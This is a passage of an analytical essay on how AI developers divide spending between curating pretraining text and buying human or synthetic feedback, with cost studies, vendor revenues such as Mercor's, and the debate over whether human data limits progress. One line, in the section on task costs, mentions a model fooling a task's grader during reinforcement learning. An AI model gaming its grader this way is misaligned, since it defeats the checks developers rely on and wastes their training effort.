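Here $f$ is the feedback bought for each model. In the example, curation's share of the budget is $n/(n+4)$, or 20 percent for one model, 50 percent for four and 80 percent for sixteen. The real effect is probably weaker, because developers can also reuse prompts, rubrics and some old comparisons.

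The two activities may also make each other more or less useful. An extra term can represent this:

$$V=\sqrt{c}+2\sqrt{f}+g\sqrt{cf}$$

With one model and $g=0.5$, each activity makes the other more valuable, and the best split moves to about 44 percent curation and 56 percent feedback. With $g=-0.05$, the two partly duplicate each other, and curation's share falls to about 7 percent. So in this example the developer should divide its money fairly evenly when the activities reinforce each other and spend most of it on the stronger one when they overlap.

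Both patterns occur in real models. Adding safety reflections to pretraining data helped only when post-training also used them, while documents explaining a model's specification partly replaced fine-tuning conversations.

The rule assumes that a developer can buy everything in small amounts. A developer can always buy one more label, but half a pretraining run may be worth very little, so in practice developers have to compare whole plans. Four studies from Georgia Tech make such comparisons for different pairs of activities. Alan Ritter is an author of all four, so they share a framework and probably some oversights.

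### Labels against more pretraining

*Pre-train or Annotate?* (Bai, Ritter and Xu, 2021) is the oldest of these studies and the closest to the question of curation against feedback. (Bai here is Fan Bai, not Yuntao Bai of the Anthropic papers.) It compares two ways to spend a fixed budget on a program that identifies the substances, equipment and actions in descriptions of laboratory work. A team could spend the whole budget on labelled sentences and use them to fine-tune BERT, a publicly available general language model, or it could first pay to pretrain a new model on relevant text and buy labels with the remaining money.

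Students labelled the sentences for $13 an hour, which came to about $0.44 a sentence for laboratory protocols, $0.60 for chemical patents and $1.02 for research articles. To curate the pretraining data, the team used classifiers to find paragraphs about procedures in 680,000 research articles and 303,000 patents, and added cooking recipes. They then repeated the procedural text six times to make it at least half of a 12-billion-word corpus. Pretraining a model called ProcBERT on this corpus took 74 hours on Google's TPU chips and cost $620.

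The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of the items that the program found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Total budget | Patents: labels only | Patents: ProcBERT and labels | Protocols: labels only | Protocols: ProcBERT and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| $1,500 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| $2,300 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 74.1 | 75.9 |

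With a $700 budget, pretraining left only $80 for labels, enough for 133 patent sentences. Spending the whole budget on labels covered 1,166 sentences and worked better. As the budget grew, extra labels helped less, and pretraining became the better choice. The two plans performed equally well at about $1,085 for patents and $775 for protocols.

In those tests the team already had labelled sentences from another kind of document. Without them, the crossover for protocols rose to about $1,395, while the one for patents did not change. Fan Bai and colleagues think this is because protocols cover more varied work, so a program needs more labelled examples of them. If so, pretraining and labels complement each other, and pretraining is worthwhile only once the program has enough labels to make use of it.

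At the crossover, the two plans scored the same but had different strengths. The model with more labels did slightly better on names that appeared in its labelled sentences. ProcBERT did better on names that neither model had seen, by 85.7 to 85.0 for patents and 57.2 to 55.8 for protocols. This suggests spending first on labels, to cover the common cases, and then on pretraining, to help with the rare ones.

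More expensive pretraining did not always give better results. Pretraining SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, would have cost an estimated $1,340. A team with $1,500 could then have afforded to annotate only 266 patent sentences, and its model would have scored 92.5, lower than plain BERT trained on 2,500. Sharing a pretrained model across projects can make pretraining worthwhile on a smaller budget. If four projects share ProcBERT, each pays $155 instead of $620.

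The study's $620 figure for curation covers computing and storage but omits much of the cost, because it excludes the staff time spent collecting and classifying the text. The team assumed this would be about the same as the time needed to manage annotators. The study also used labels that had right answers, which most preference judgments don't have. Today's free models are far better than BERT, so a new pretraining run would presumably need a much larger budget to be worthwhile.

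### Labels against computing

*Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compared two ways of spending a fixed budget to improve a model with 60 million parameters, small enough to run cheaply. One was to buy more human labels. The other was distillation, which meant training an 11-billion-parameter model on the labels already bought, then training the small model to imitate the large one's output probabilities on unlabelled text. Labels cost between 13 and 37 cents each on the six tasks, and an hour on a GPU cost $1.875.

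| Task and labels already bought | Extra money | Score with more labels | Score with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols, 1,000 | $100 | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| Laboratory protocols, 5,000 | $100 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Laboratory protocols, 5,000 | $200 | 68.6 | 71.8 |
| Fact checking, 1,000 | $150 | 49.8 | 71.7 |
| Fact checking, 5,000 | $150 | 68.9 | 74.8 |

Distillation did better in almost every case. It did worse in the second row because fine-tuning the large model on 5,000 examples used most of the $100, which left only enough for distillation on 7,000 unlabelled sentences. With another $100, distillation was ahead. As in the pretraining study, the first part of the money goes on a fixed cost and produces nothing by itself.

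Labeling sometimes matched distillation when it had a much larger budget. For fact checking, it took $1,032 worth of labels to match $101 worth of distillation, and $12,899 worth to do clearly better. For writing paraphrases, $14,469 worth of labels produced a score of 69.3, while $245 worth of distillation produced 73.8.

Computing cannot replace people here, because the large model needed human labels before it could be used to teach the small one. The practical question is how many labels to buy before switching to distillation. Kang and colleagues found that on small budgets it was best to buy more labels and distil on 10,000 unlabelled examples. On larger budgets it was worth distilling on 100,000, because by then the teacher was much better than the student.

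They also checked whether the extra unlabelled text explained the gain. When the teacher was no larger than the student, training on 100,000 unlabelled examples gave 65.2 on protocols, compared with 70.6 for the large teacher. The benefit therefore came from what the large model had learned in pretraining. They counted that pretraining as free, which is right for a team that can download the model, but a developer of new base models has to pay for it.

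### Demonstrations against preferences

Within post-training, a developer can buy example answers for SFT or comparisons for preference training. LIMA, the 2023 paper that proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, is the historical case for using a small, hand-picked set of examples. It fine-tuned a large base model on 1,000 of them and used no preference data.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) varied how they divided training examples between SFT and DPO in over 1,000 fine-tuning runs. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and each run used between 100 and 20,000 examples in total. The four tasks were summarising, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving primary-school mathematics problems.

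With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best, which is consistent with LIMA's results. Above that, the best share of preference data grew with the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT, so a bad split can waste most of a labelling budget.

Skipping SFT hurt results, especially in mathematics. The researchers read 50 answers by hand and found that the base model often gave just a word or a phrase, even when prompted to work step by step. DPO discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, so the model was slow to learn a format it had hardly ever used. Giving less than 10 percent of the examples to SFT solved this and improved results on analytical tests by 15 to 20 percent. In terms of the allocation rule, the first few demonstrations are valuable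 mainly because they make all the preference data more useful.

These splits are by number of examples, but a demonstration may cost more than a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues spent $0.0023 on GPT-4o for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each comparison. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. If a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, demonstrations that make up a quarter of the examples take up two-fifths of the budget. The researchers tested cost ratios from ten to one down to one to five, and SFT alone was better value only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

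The study used only preference data fixed in advance, so it did not test fresh comparisons of the current model's answers, where feedback has its clearest advantage over example answers. The best ratio may also depend on the model. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) points out that Raghavendra and colleagues found a broad trend but no way to locate the best split without trying many. They also did not establish whether their findings carry over to larger models, according to the paper. It proposes looking for a range of nearly optimal splits, which seems more realistic than looking for a single ratio.

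### Human against synthetic preferences

Lee and colleagues found AI and human labels about equally useful when they compared equal numbers of each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared the human and synthetic data that equal amounts of money would buy. They put the current price of a human preference example at $1.30 and of a synthetic one at $0.0102 for helpful dialogue or $0.0194 for summaries. So $100 buys 76 human examples, about 9,800 synthetic conversations or about 5,200 synthetic summaries.

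An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated the synthetic data by playing users with randomly chosen personas, writing the conversations or forum posts, and producing two answers to each. Qwen-3-32B then chose the better answer. The human data came from existing collections, mainly HelpSteer3, in which instructed raters compared assistants' answers, and the Reddit summaries that several earlier studies used.

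The team spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on each kind of data, and tested a $13,000 budget for human data only. It trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on every dataset, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs. An AI judge compared each model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the model's answer.

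On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen stopped improving, and Olmo 3's win rate dropped from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the budget rose to $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3 performed about as well as the untrained models at budgets up to $1,000, but did well with $13,000 worth of data. With that much data, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

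On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached 59 percent with $13,000 of human data and 72 percent with synthetic data. Qwen, which could already summarise, first got worse:

| Human summary comparisons | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The first $300 of fine-tuning data made the model worse, and after $7,800 it had done little more than recover. The team suggests that a small fine-tuning set can damage an ability the model already has, and that improving the ability takes more data. If that's right, a developer who tries a few hundred human examples to see whether they help may get a misleading result.

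#### Why mixing failed

The team also divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data and trained on both together. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. With Llama's summaries it did worse than either. The price gap makes it hard to mix by money, because

$$\frac{n_{\text{synthetic}}}{n_{\text{human}}}=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{synthetic}}}$$

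where $\alpha$ is the share of the budget spent on human data. For helpfulness the price ratio is about 130. Even if 90 percent of the money goes to people, there are more than 14 synthetic examples for each human one, and a split of 99 to 1 still leaves slightly more synthetic examples than human ones. The team therefore tried only splits between 95 to 5 and 99 to 1.

Banerjee and colleagues tested only one way of combining human and synthetic data, at one budget, so their conclusion that developers do better to choose one source is too strong as general advice. Human labels can be more useful as a guide for the cheaper AI labels. Liu and colleagues, whose Skywork system worked this way, recommend setting the human budget first and spending the rest on AI labelling. In their comparison, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8 percent of the data, beat the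 best earlier open reward models. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing whether small amounts of targeted human data could raise the limit that synthetic data reaches.

#### How far to trust the result

An AI judge scored all of these models, and the evidence that it matches human judgment is weaker for summaries than for helpfulness. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time, so their judgments were a weak standard for testing the judge. With only 50 comparisons per task, each of these figures could easily be off by more than 10 points.

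The judge's instructions made conciseness a condition that a summary had to meet before its content counted, which may also have helped the models trained on synthetic summaries. Those models wrote 92 tokens on average, against 213 for models trained on human comparisons. Brevity can't explain the whole result, though, because the model trained on a mixture wrote the shortest summaries, at 37 tokens, and didn't win.

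The price of a human label comes from a different project. It is the $60,000 that Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models in 2022, divided by the number of attacks. The team found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow. HelpSteer3 examples average 1,052 tokens, so careful raters would probably need longer, and Lambert estimates that a human label costs from $1 to above $10. At $5 per label, the $13,000 tier would cost $50,000. A more realistic price would therefore favor synthetic data even more.

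The data could have been made more cheaply. The judge voted 32 times on every pair, which cost $1,053 for helpfulness, while writing all the conversations cost less than $16. A single vote matched the majority 92 percent of the time. Using one vote per pair would have cut the total cost to less than a twentieth, but some labels would have been wrong.

A more basic objection is that the synthetic data was cheap because other people had already paid for human data. The Tülu model that wrote the answers is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three base models in the test. Training Llama on those answers was partly a way of copying post-training that had already been done, much as the small models in Kang and colleagues' study copied a larger one. The judge had also been through post-training. A cent per example is the right price for a developer who can download such models, but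 it is not the cost of doing without human judgement.

The experiment also tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data might overtake synthetic data at $3,000 or at $12,000. Banerjee and colleagues say that a stronger generator could raise the level at which synthetic data stops improving. Still, these details are unlikely to change the finding that a few hundred dollars goes much further on synthetic data than on human data.

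Human data also varied greatly in quality. Training on a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit scores made all three of the team's models worse, and filtering the data by topic and score didn't help. DataComp-LM, however, had good results using highly rated Reddit posts to choose pretraining text. Votes seem to be better evidence of whether a page is worth reading than of how an assistant should answer, so the same human judgements may be more useful in curation than in feedback.

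### Pricing a curated pretraining run

None of these experiments compares a modern curated pretraining run with a contract for human preference data, but we can at least compare the prices of the two. Tice and colleagues, who added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining, generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text and used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per model.

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For generating text, Banerjee and colleagues give a July 2026 price of $0.59 per million output tokens from Qwen-3-32B, which is about the size of some of the models that generated the documents. In November, *CloudGPU API Pricing*, a page that tracks one provider's rates, listed $2.70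 for the newer Qwen3.8 27B.

| | Lower prices | Higher prices |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100-hours | $54,800 | $70,600 |
| 11 billion synthetic tokens | $6,500 | $29,700 |
| Total | $61,300 | $100,300 |

The example contract for preference data cost about $500,000, or five to eight times as much. The table includes both the aligned and the misaligned synthetic documents, although each model used only half of that text. But it leaves out staff time, the prompts sent to the writing models and any reasoning those models did before writing.

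GPU prices also vary widely. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for reserved H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a page updated in October 2026. At that rate, the computing alone would cost $119,400. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that prices for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Kang and colleagues expected computing to become cheaper relative to human labour. Over the longer term it did, since they priced the older and slower A100 at $3.75 an hour, but a developer can't count on this happening every year.

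Comparing prices doesn't show which purchase does more good, because there is no common scale for their benefits. Tice and colleagues measured how often a model chose the worse of two actions in dilemmas about AI, while a preference contract might buy clearer explanations, better code or a more suitable tone. Given the prices, the contract would have to do five to eight times as much good to be equally good value.

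Even the prices depend on what the developer would have done anyway. Most of the $61,300 pays for the model rather than the curation. A developer already planning to pretrain a model of this size would need about 1 percent more computing for the added documents, or 200 GPU-hours, which cost $550. Its main extra expense would be a few thousand dollars for the text. But finding out whether the documents work requires a second model trained without them, and Tice and colleagues trained four models for their main comparison, which would cost about $219,000 at the lower GPU price.

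The comparison also depends on the size of the model. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 277 times as much computing as one of Tice and colleagues' models, or about 5.5 million H100-hours, which cost $15 million. The $500,000 contract need not grow with the model. It costs far more than a pretraining run for a small research model, but about a thirtieth as much as one for a large commercial model. Rerunning pretraining is therefore a reasonable way to fix a fault in the training text of a small model, but a very poor one for a large model.

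Adding the text late is much cheaper. In the version where Tice and colleagues added it latest, the model needed another 1 billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic. If computing time rises in proportion to the number of tokens, this training takes about 36 GPU-hours, or $100. The text costs another $300 to $1,350. The total would buy 400 to 1,450 human comparisons at $1 each.

### The missing experiment

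No published experiment appears to divide a fixed amount of money between curating pretraining text and collecting preferences. The closest studies divide computing power instead of money.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) works out the best way to divide a fixed compute budget among pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning in a simplified setting. Pretraining gets the largest share. Better pretraining raises the share of the remaining compute that should go to reinforcement learning, which is evidence that the two complement each other. As the total budget grows, reinforcement learning's share first rises and then falls.

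*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to the results of actual training runs and uses it to find the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining is the better use of a small computing budget, and reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. The paper does not report the later fall in this share that the analytical model predicts, perhaps because its runs are too small to reach it.

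Neither result shows whether a developer should spend its data budget on hiring someone to improve its filters or someone to compare answers. The amount of computing used for pretraining doesn't measure the quality of the text, and reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing without any new human judgements.

Researchers could afford to run the missing experiment. They could prepare pretraining text with three levels of spending on curation, train a model on each version, and then train copies of each model on three different amounts of preference data. Comparing the nine resulting models would show how much an extra dollar spent on each activity helps, and whether each activity makes the other more useful. People who took no part in the labelling should judge the models' abilities and behaviour.

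The three pretraining runs would cost about $164,000 with models like Tice and colleagues' and the lower GPU price. Raters should compare each model's own answers, so the three models can't share labels. If the largest amount tested is 20,000 comparisons per model, at $1 each, the labels would add $60,000. Varying the text only in midtraining would cut the computing bill to about $16,000 and make the labels the larger expense, but it would miss any benefit that depends on the model seeing the text from the start. Researchers would also have to run the experiment at more than one scale, because Minder and colleagues' results depended on scale.

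## What large AI developers spend on human data, and whether it limits them

Large AI developers have to divide a budget between curation and feedback every year, although no experiment has shown how to do it, and some of the sums they spend are now public. They pay outside vendors billions of dollars a year for human work. Much of this money now goes to specialists who write tasks for models instead of to people who rate chatbot answers. Some people in the field think the supply of such work will decide how fast AI improves, while others think developers could manage with far less of it.

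### From rating answers to writing tasks

*The state of post-training in 2025* (Lambert, 2025) roughly estimates that Meta spent well under $1 million on post-training for the first LLaMA in early 2023, $10 to $20 million for Llama 2 later that year, and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Most of this went to staff and data. At Lambert's price of $5 to $20 per human preference, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million, so labels could account for most of its total. Meta used a similar amount of preference data for Llama 3.1 but had about 200 people working on post-training. At an assumed $250,000 each, their salaries alone would come to $50 million. The increase from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 therefore probably went mostly to researchers and engineers.

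AI judges have since taken over many routine comparisons, while reinforcement learning has created demand for tasks with reliable checks, and for rubrics where no program can do the checking. Writing these tasks and rubrics takes hours of skilled work. In *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese profile of the vendor Mercor, 周 (2026) describes how engineers made one kind of task for a coding test. An engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines showing symptoms of a fault among them. The engineer also sets up chat messages, monitoring tools, a working copy of the software and a reference repair. The model has to find and fix the fault. Developers can use the package to test a model or, with some changes, to train one.

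A lawyer doing this job writes a legal problem and a rubric for grading the answers. The criteria might include whether an answer cites the right provision and whether it misses an important risk. On some Mercor projects, one expert writes the task and a second approves it or sends it back. If a model keeps failing at one type of contract, its developer can order tasks about that type.

Mercor began in 2023 by finding Indian engineers for American start-ups. It later recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI developers through Scale AI, an older labelling company, and then started selling to the developers directly. Its recruiting system could already quickly find people with unusual skills, which is much of what developers now need from a vendor.

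### What the work pays

*AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Most people earn much less. Mercor claimed on its website that pay averaged $86 an hour in January, according to Fortune (2026). It paid some workers $21 an hour for a project on short videos for Meta, which ended suddenly in November 2025, and then invited them to another project at $16. Mercor called the reporting on this inaccurate, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, later said the company had told recruits the first project was temporary.

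Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, reports that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. In May 2026, only slightly more than 30,000 contractors were active each week. The company paid them a little more than $14 million a week, or about $470 each, which is five or six hours of work at the average rate from January. By August, Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

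### What a task costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments, and published the results in an Epoch AI newsletter. The prices they collected vary widely.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for a model to practise on | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
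| Contract with a vendor | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

If a vendor passes on two-thirds of its revenue to experts, as Mercor does, a developer pays about $129 per hour for an expert who earns $86. At that rate, $200 per task pays for about an hour and a half of writing, checking and revising, and $2,000 pays for about fifteen hours.

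Training a model on a task usually costs more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. If the model can fool the grader of a $500 task, most of the money wasted is the spending on computing. Spending another $500 to make the grader reliable would raise the total cost by 17 percent, from $2,900 to $3,400, which is probably worth it.

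Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Developers want the model to succeed on a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion in computing at Mechanize's rate of $2,400 per task. A developer that doubles its spending on tasks therefore also needs much more computing to use them.

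### What vendors earn

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents. That was 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that make foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude), and Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

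Mercor's gross revenue is everything its customers pay, including the money it passes on to contractors. 周 reports that contractors received about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million of the $614 million. Sacra, an investment-research company, gives a similar range of 60 to 70 percent in *Mercor*. Gross revenue is the right figure for what developers spend, because they pay for the vendor's recruiting and quality control as well as the experts' time.

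The business has grown extremely fast. Mercor's gross revenue two years earlier was $10 million, according to Hornstein in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. Sacra estimates that it had reached an annualized $3 billion by the end of October 2026, a figure that projects revenue from a recent short period over a whole year. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training when The Information reported on it, up from $550 million in January. Both companies' figures are gross, and annualized revenue overstates what a fast-growing company has actually earned.

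Mercor told potential investors that it expects nearly $69 billion in revenue in 2030, with less than a third of it from model makers. It expects 57 percent to come from large companies outside AI, which would pay it to test and train models for their own work. Mercor made this forecast while it was raising money, and in November it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

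### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang estimate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They conclude that human data will be the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue.

They estimated the cost of data by adding up the estimated revenue of vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the cost of the final training runs of leading models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. So they compare the vendors' revenue from all customers with the cost of only the final training runs of a few models. Scale AI, for example, worked for Google (Weinberg, *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*), but none of the six models is Google's.

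Final runs are also a small part of what developers spend on computing. Before a final run, a developer pays for smaller experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final runs' share at three companies. If $s$ is that share, then

$$\frac{\text{data}}{\text{research computing}}=\frac{\text{data}}{\text{final runs}}\times\frac{\text{final runs}}{\text{research computing}}=3.1\,s$$

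| Company | Period of spending | Final runs' share | Data cost relative to research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | 0.70 |

When research computing is included, data costs between about a third and two-thirds as much as computing, rather than three times as much. This correction is rough because the samples don't match. Of the three companies, only OpenAI made one of the models that Zhu and Kang name, and only its figures are for the same year. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese developers. They spent $216 million and $141 million on research computing, while OpenAI spent $5 billion. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share would be at least 12.2 percent, and the ratio of data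 costs to computing costs would be at least 0.38.

The lower end is more believable for large developers, and even that may be too high. Scale AI's 2024 revenue from all its customers was about $870 million, equal to 17 percent of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing. But vendor revenue excludes what developers spend on their own data teams, and Barber and Denain heard that developers have been moving more of this work in-house.

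Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024. The whole market can't have grown that much. Weinberg reports that Scale's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, so Scale alone must have sold about $100 million in the first half of 2023, and 88 times that would be $8.8 billion. The figure may be an average of individual companies' growth rates, since Zhu and Kang say it comes largely from Mercor, which had hardly any revenue in 2023.

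Their two case studies have a different problem. They assume a price for the data. MiniMax used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing in reinforcement learning for its M1 model. Zhu and Kang assumed that human labels would cost $100 per example, or $14 million in total, which is 28 times the cost of the computing, but MiniMax didn't report paying that. Even if it had, $14 million is only a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. The other case, a small model for writing database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples that might have cost $60,000. This does show that a small team with a free base model can easily spend more on labels than on computing, but a company that pretrains its own models is in a very different position.

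More recent figures also show much higher spending on computing than on human data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on research computing in 2026. One estimate from the same year puts the combined annual revenue of all data vendors at about $7 billion, less than half that amount.

### The argument that data is the binding constraint

The $7 billion estimate comes from Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, who nevertheless expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. (Stargate is OpenAI's project for building enormous data centres.) Depue thinks developers have the methods they need to automate most office work and will have enough computing power, but lack data about how people do that work.

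Models have improved as developers increased computing and data together. The internet provided the data for free, but it contains only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and developers will soon have used it all. They are also running out of hard mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check. Much of what people know about their jobs is in company files or in their heads and was never on the internet. Even a model that learns more efficiently can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Depue believes current models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those fields.

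By the same argument, spending might keep growing even as each new dataset covers something more obscure. A system that does 99 percent of a job still needs a person to do the rest, so the data that fills the last gap can be worth more than the data that filled the first.

Spending would have to nearly double every year to grow from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030. That is slower than Mercor and Handshake are growing now, though small companies often grow at rates that a large industry can't sustain. Mercor's own forecast implies that model makers will pay it less than $23 billion in 2030, so more than $77 billion would have to go to other vendors, licences for private data and the developers' own collection, all of which Depue counts. Computing budgets could certainly support such a sum. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's compute commitments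 alone come to roughly $800 billion, although these presumably cover many years.

### The argument that developers could manage with less

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, takes nearly the opposite view. He estimates that AI progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on paying experts to make or label individual pieces of data.

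The argument is partly about what counts as spending on data. Greenblatt separates paying people to produce examples from research into better ways to produce and choose them. A better mixture of web text, such as FineWeb, counts as research because the people who develop it hardly need to understand individual documents. Developers spend far more on researchers and on computing for experiments than on examples produced by experts.

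Greenblatt also expects AI to speed up data production more than most other work, and thinks better models and better research explain most of the recent improvement in training environments. In Greenblatt's view, human labelling mostly requires decent general judgement, and only sometimes more expertise than the model has. Skills also seem to transfer. Anthropic's models keep improving at mathematics and cybersecurity, although the company does not appear to employ large numbers of mathematicians and security experts as labellers.

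Depue uses almost the same examples to argue the reverse. Depue thinks OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity came from a deliberate effort to collect midtraining text and build reinforcement learning tasks, with research teams assigned to the work. Greenblatt would count much of that effort as research. So the two could agree about what happened inside these companies and still disagree about whether "data" was responsible.

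Their predictions also conflict less than they seem to. A slowdown of 25 percent would make three years of progress take four, and a company in a close race would pay a great deal to avoid that. Some companies evidently already spend more than $100 million. Model makers paid Mercor about $559 million in six months. If the five named model makers among its customers (the three large developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab) had split this equally, each would have paid $112 million. Other customers paid some of it, and it covers testing models as well as training them, but the largest buyers probably paid more than an equal share. Greenblatt's claim is about how much progress the extra money buys, and that progress may still be worth the money.

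### Why a small share of the budget doesn't settle it

How much a cap would hurt depends on whether a developer can replace expert data with something else. A simple model makes this clearer. Let $a$ be the share of its budget that a developer now spends on expert data, and $d$ the fraction of that data it could still afford under a cap. If it had divided its budget sensibly before the cap, and everything else stays the same, the speed of progress relative to before is

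$$P=\big(a\,d^{\rho}+1-a\big)^{1/\rho}$$

where a lower value of $\rho$ means that other inputs are a poorer substitute for expert data. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on such data and a cap cuts this to $100 million, so $d=0.2$. If it also spends $19 billion on research computing, expert data is about 3 percent of the total. The table also shows the result for a company where the share is 10 percent.

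| How well other inputs replace expert data | Slowdown if data is 3% of budget | Slowdown if data is 10% of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly well ($\rho$ close to 0) | 5% | 15% |
| Poorly ($\rho=-1$) | 11% | 29% |
| Not at all ($\rho\to-\infty$) | 80% | 80% |

Greenblatt's estimate of less than 25 percent holds in three of the four cases where some replacement is possible. If none is possible, the cap is disastrous even for a company that spent very little on data, which is what it would mean for data to be the binding constraint. So spending figures alone, including the ratio of 3.1 and its corrected versions, can't show who is right.

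The model also assumes that a company can buy as much good data as it wants at the going price, but Barber and Denain's interviewees said otherwise. One founder of an environment company said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. If this is typical, data may be a small share of developers' budgets because they can't get enough of it at the quality they want. But better management and AI tools for checking tasks might then help more than higher pay for experts, which is closer to Greenblatt's position.

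### What evidence would help

The most direct test would be for a developer to pick an occupation, such as accounting, and train three copies of the same model with the same amount of computing power. The first would get tasks written by accountants. The second would get accounting tasks written by models, and the money saved would pay researchers to improve those tasks. The third would get only expert tasks from other occupations. All three should then be tested on accounting tasks that none of them had practised, written by someone other than the vendor. Depue's view predicts that the first copy would do much better than the others. If the other two came close, that would support Greenblatt.

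There is a little evidence on each side. According to Sacra, a model trained on nearly 2,000 expert cases from Mercor came first on the corporate law part of one of Mercor's benchmarks, completing 26.6 percent of tasks correctly on the first attempt. At $2,000 a case, that data would have cost about $4 million, so a modest purchase can apparently improve a model in the field the data covers. But Mercor made both the data and the test, and the result doesn't show what equally expensive synthetic data would have done. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities, which counts against relying on transfer, although the interviewee's company sells environments.

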